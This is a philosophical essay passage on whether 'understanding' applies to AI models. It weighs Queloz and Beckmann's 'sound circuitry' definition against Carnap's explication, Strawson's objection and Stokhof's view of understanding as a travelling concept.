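Queloz and Beckmann think that we need the concept of understanding but shouldn't apply it to AI unchanged. They defend the first claim with the *reintroduction argument*, in which their doctor with the unusual case tries to decide, without using any mental vocabulary, whether to trust the model's diagnosis.

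She could describe the model's calculations mathematically. But that description is equally true when the model gives a ludicrous diagnosis, so it doesn't help her.

She could look at the model's record. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark is encouraging, but a model might achieve it with shortcuts. She would rather know how the model has done with patients like this one. But which patients are relevantly similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she was asking the model.

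So she has to consider the process inside the model that produces its answers, since that process will still be there for the next patient. She might decide to trust pattern-matching only if it tracks how the disease's causes and symptoms depend on one another. Queloz and Beckmann say she is then drawing the old distinction between understanding medicine and parroting it, whatever she calls that distinction. The other tests she could use also correspond to philosophers' theories of understanding.

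This is convincing against anyone who would rely only on mathematical descriptions and benchmark scores, but it is less clear that the doctor has brought back the concept of *understanding*. She also trusts a mercury thermometer with a new patient because of what happens inside it (mercury expands as it warms), and she doesn't think the thermometer understands fever. A deflationist could say that she needs only the concept of a reliable instrument. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that a thermometer tracks one quantity, whereas a diagnostic model has to track many that depend on one another. But this looks like a difference of degree, so we could still argue about where understanding begins.

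The reintroduction argument defeats removing "understanding" without a replacement, but it also doesn't count against splitting it into several narrower terms. Queloz and Beckmann say that any useful replacement must serve some of the functions that theories of understanding describe, and that the theories disagree about which functions are central. Someone could replace the word with four terms, one for each of the tests the doctor might use. Together, these would amount to the old concept only if models that passed one test usually passed the others, which people who want to split the category doubt. Machery likewise proposed replacing "concept" with "prototype", "exemplar" and "theory".

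### Understanding as sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann's own proposal is to redefine the word for AI. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from *sound circuitry*. This is some combination of features, connections and circuits whose structure roughly matches, and not by accident, the structure of whatever the task is about. It must match well enough that the model would reliably give correct answers by using it. For a model to understand a case, its sound circuitry has to meet four conditions:

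1. It is present somewhere in the network.
2. The case activates it.
3. The model applies it to the case correctly.
4. It controls the answer, without less reliable mechanisms overriding it.

Because models are polyphonic, the circuitry may combine several mechanisms and need not be the same on every occasion.

The definition separates the *depth* of a model's understanding from its *hold*. Depth is how accurate and general the sound circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model applies it correctly and lets it control the answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model is always wrong when its sound circuitry isn't in control. Then

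$$\text{score} = \text{share of cases in which it has control} \times \text{accuracy when it does}$$

A model whose circuitry is in control in 75% of cases, and right in 98% of those, scores 73.5%. So does a model whose circuitry is in control in 98% of cases and right in 75% of those. The benchmark score doesn't distinguish these models, but they need different remedies. The first may need only some further training in how to use the circuitry it has, while the second needs to learn more medicine.

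Anyone who says that a model understands something must also state the scope of the claim, including how much the model can write before answering. A claim about one ability doesn't automatically extend to another, so sound circuitry for diagnosing preeclampsia may not help the model explain it. Ruth and Daniel would still have to make two claims about their model, just as they did with subscripts, so the new definition does much of what splitting would do. "Sound circuitry", like "principled understanding", may also cover things too varied to form a single kind.

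The main drawback is that nobody can yet check the four conditions for most of a frontier model's answers. Queloz and Beckmann reply that researchers can study one type of task without reconstructing the whole model, and that companies increasingly publish some such evidence when they release a model. A doctor without this evidence can still test whether the diagnosis changes appropriately when she alters details that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as blood pressure. These tests are good, but the doctor doesn't need the new definition to run them.

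*Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a rival definition, judging whether a system understands a subject by how it answers questions. It concluded that the language models of the time did not understand any nontrivial subject, because they were unreliable, unpredictable and occasionally ridiculous. If one hospital adopts this definition and another adopts Queloz and Beckmann's, their doctors could have a new verbal dispute. In *On Travelling Concepts* (2025), Martin Stokhof asks who has the authority to improve other people's concepts, and how they would persuade anyone to use the improved versions.

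### Does a new definition change the subject?

Someone who redefines "understanding" may answer a different question from the one people asked. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted that risk. He regarded many philosophical problems as verbal disputes, as Chalmers notes in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, and in 1950 he recommended *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should resemble the old one but can depart from it to be more precise, simpler or more useful for stating general laws.

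One of Carnap's examples was "fish". People used to count whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because the animals it covered had more in common. Chalmers mentions Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who knows that whales have lungs and warm blood and still insists that they are fish. Zoologists couldn't prove him wrong by teaching him another fact about whales, but their way of classifying animals is better for their purposes.

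P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication doesn't help someone puzzled by the everyday concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs, but someone who needs to cut thin slices of tissue for a microscope should use a tool made for that.

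Each of them is right about some of the people who ask whether a model understands. The doctor with an unexpected diagnosis wants to know whether she can rely on it, and Queloz and Beckmann designed their definition for that purpose. A frightened patient who asks whether the hospital's chatbot understands what she is going through is more like Strawson's man with a sigh. *Understanding Understanding* mentions that we can show we understand someone's sorrow with a kind look and an embrace, but sets such cases aside to focus on answering questions. If the hospital tells her that its chatbot understands her, meaning only that it has sound circuitry for replying to frightened people, she will probably take this to mean something else.

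Redefining a word is safer when its audience knows about the change. Physicists define "work" so that someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does none. This causes little trouble because people don't use the physics definition to decide everyday matters such as pay. But AI researchers can't easily confine a technical sense of "understanding" to their field, since the public uses their systems and reads about their results.

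### Leaving the word loose

Stokhof doesn't think that "understanding" needs a single definition. He calls it a *travelling concept*, one that people recognise as the same in different activities although its content changes to suit each one. "Explanation" is another travelling concept. We explain why somebody is angry, what caused an experiment's result and how to do a piece of calculus, and it would be strange to insist that only one of these uses of the word is correct.

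He treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and observes that we judge it relative to a comparison class. For example, someone may understand calculus well for a high-school student but badly for an engineer.

A word as loose as "understands" works for people partly because listeners know the comparison class. If a teacher says that a girl understands fractions well for a seven-year-old, her next teacher learns a lot, because he knows what seven-year-olds can usually do. "The model understands preeclampsia as well as a final-year medical student" tells us less. Such a student can usually also explain the diagnosis and notice an absurd entry in the patient's notes, but we can't assume that the model can. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "jagged intelligence" for this mix of superhuman performance and very basic failures. The word would be safer if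 the speaker named the tasks on which the model and the student were alike.

Stokhof has other reasons for caution. He thinks we expect something that understands to respond sensibly to its wider situation. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill, because it can't tell when a reminder is inappropriate. A pocket calculator is much better at arithmetic than we are, but it only follows rules we gave it, so we treat it as an extension of our own abilities. This explains why few people would say that a calculator understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann's definition doesn't explain this, because a calculator seems to meet their four conditions for addition.

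Stokhof also thinks that human understanding of language is inseparable from action. We wouldn't say that somebody knew where Amsterdam was if he could answer "in the Netherlands" but couldn't find Amsterdam or the Netherlands on a map. Stokhof concludes that a chatbot without a body can't understand language as humans do, and that people who call its ability "understanding language" are *forking* the concept. He leaves open whether the concept would still be forked when applied to systems that can also act. He thinks much depends on whether people accept those systems as participants in important human activities.

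How people decide to use the word "understanding" doesn't change which abilities go together. If a hospital accepts a model as a member of its team, the staff may start to say that the model understands preeclampsia, but that won't make its explanations any better. Stokhof also argues that if understanding weren't a travelling concept, we would agree on what a system has to do to show that it understands. This doesn't follow, since doctors can disagree about how to diagnose a single disease.

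Queloz, in *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, suggests that we treat "understanding" as a metaphor when we apply it to AI. When a driver says that her engine is complaining, we infer that something is wrong and needs attention, but not that the engine is unhappy. When we say that a person understands something, we expect her to handle new cases, trust her on the subject, and take her to be conscious and responsible for what she says. Queloz thinks that calling a model's ability "understanding" invites us to find out which of these implications hold for it. In his view, people who say that models simply do understand have stopped noticing the metaphor, while people who refuse to say so notice only the ways in which it doesn't fit.

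This would be a good policy if everybody remembered that the word was a metaphor. But Queloz also describes how metaphors turn into ordinary words as people get used to them. Few people who buy a computer with more memory think about human remembering. That does no harm, because nobody expects a memory chip to remember things the way a person does. A chatbot that says "I understand how you feel" is much easier to take literally. Queloz points out that people can start to notice a forgotten metaphor again. A bad enough answer from a model might remind them that "understand" is one, but somebody may already have acted on that answer.
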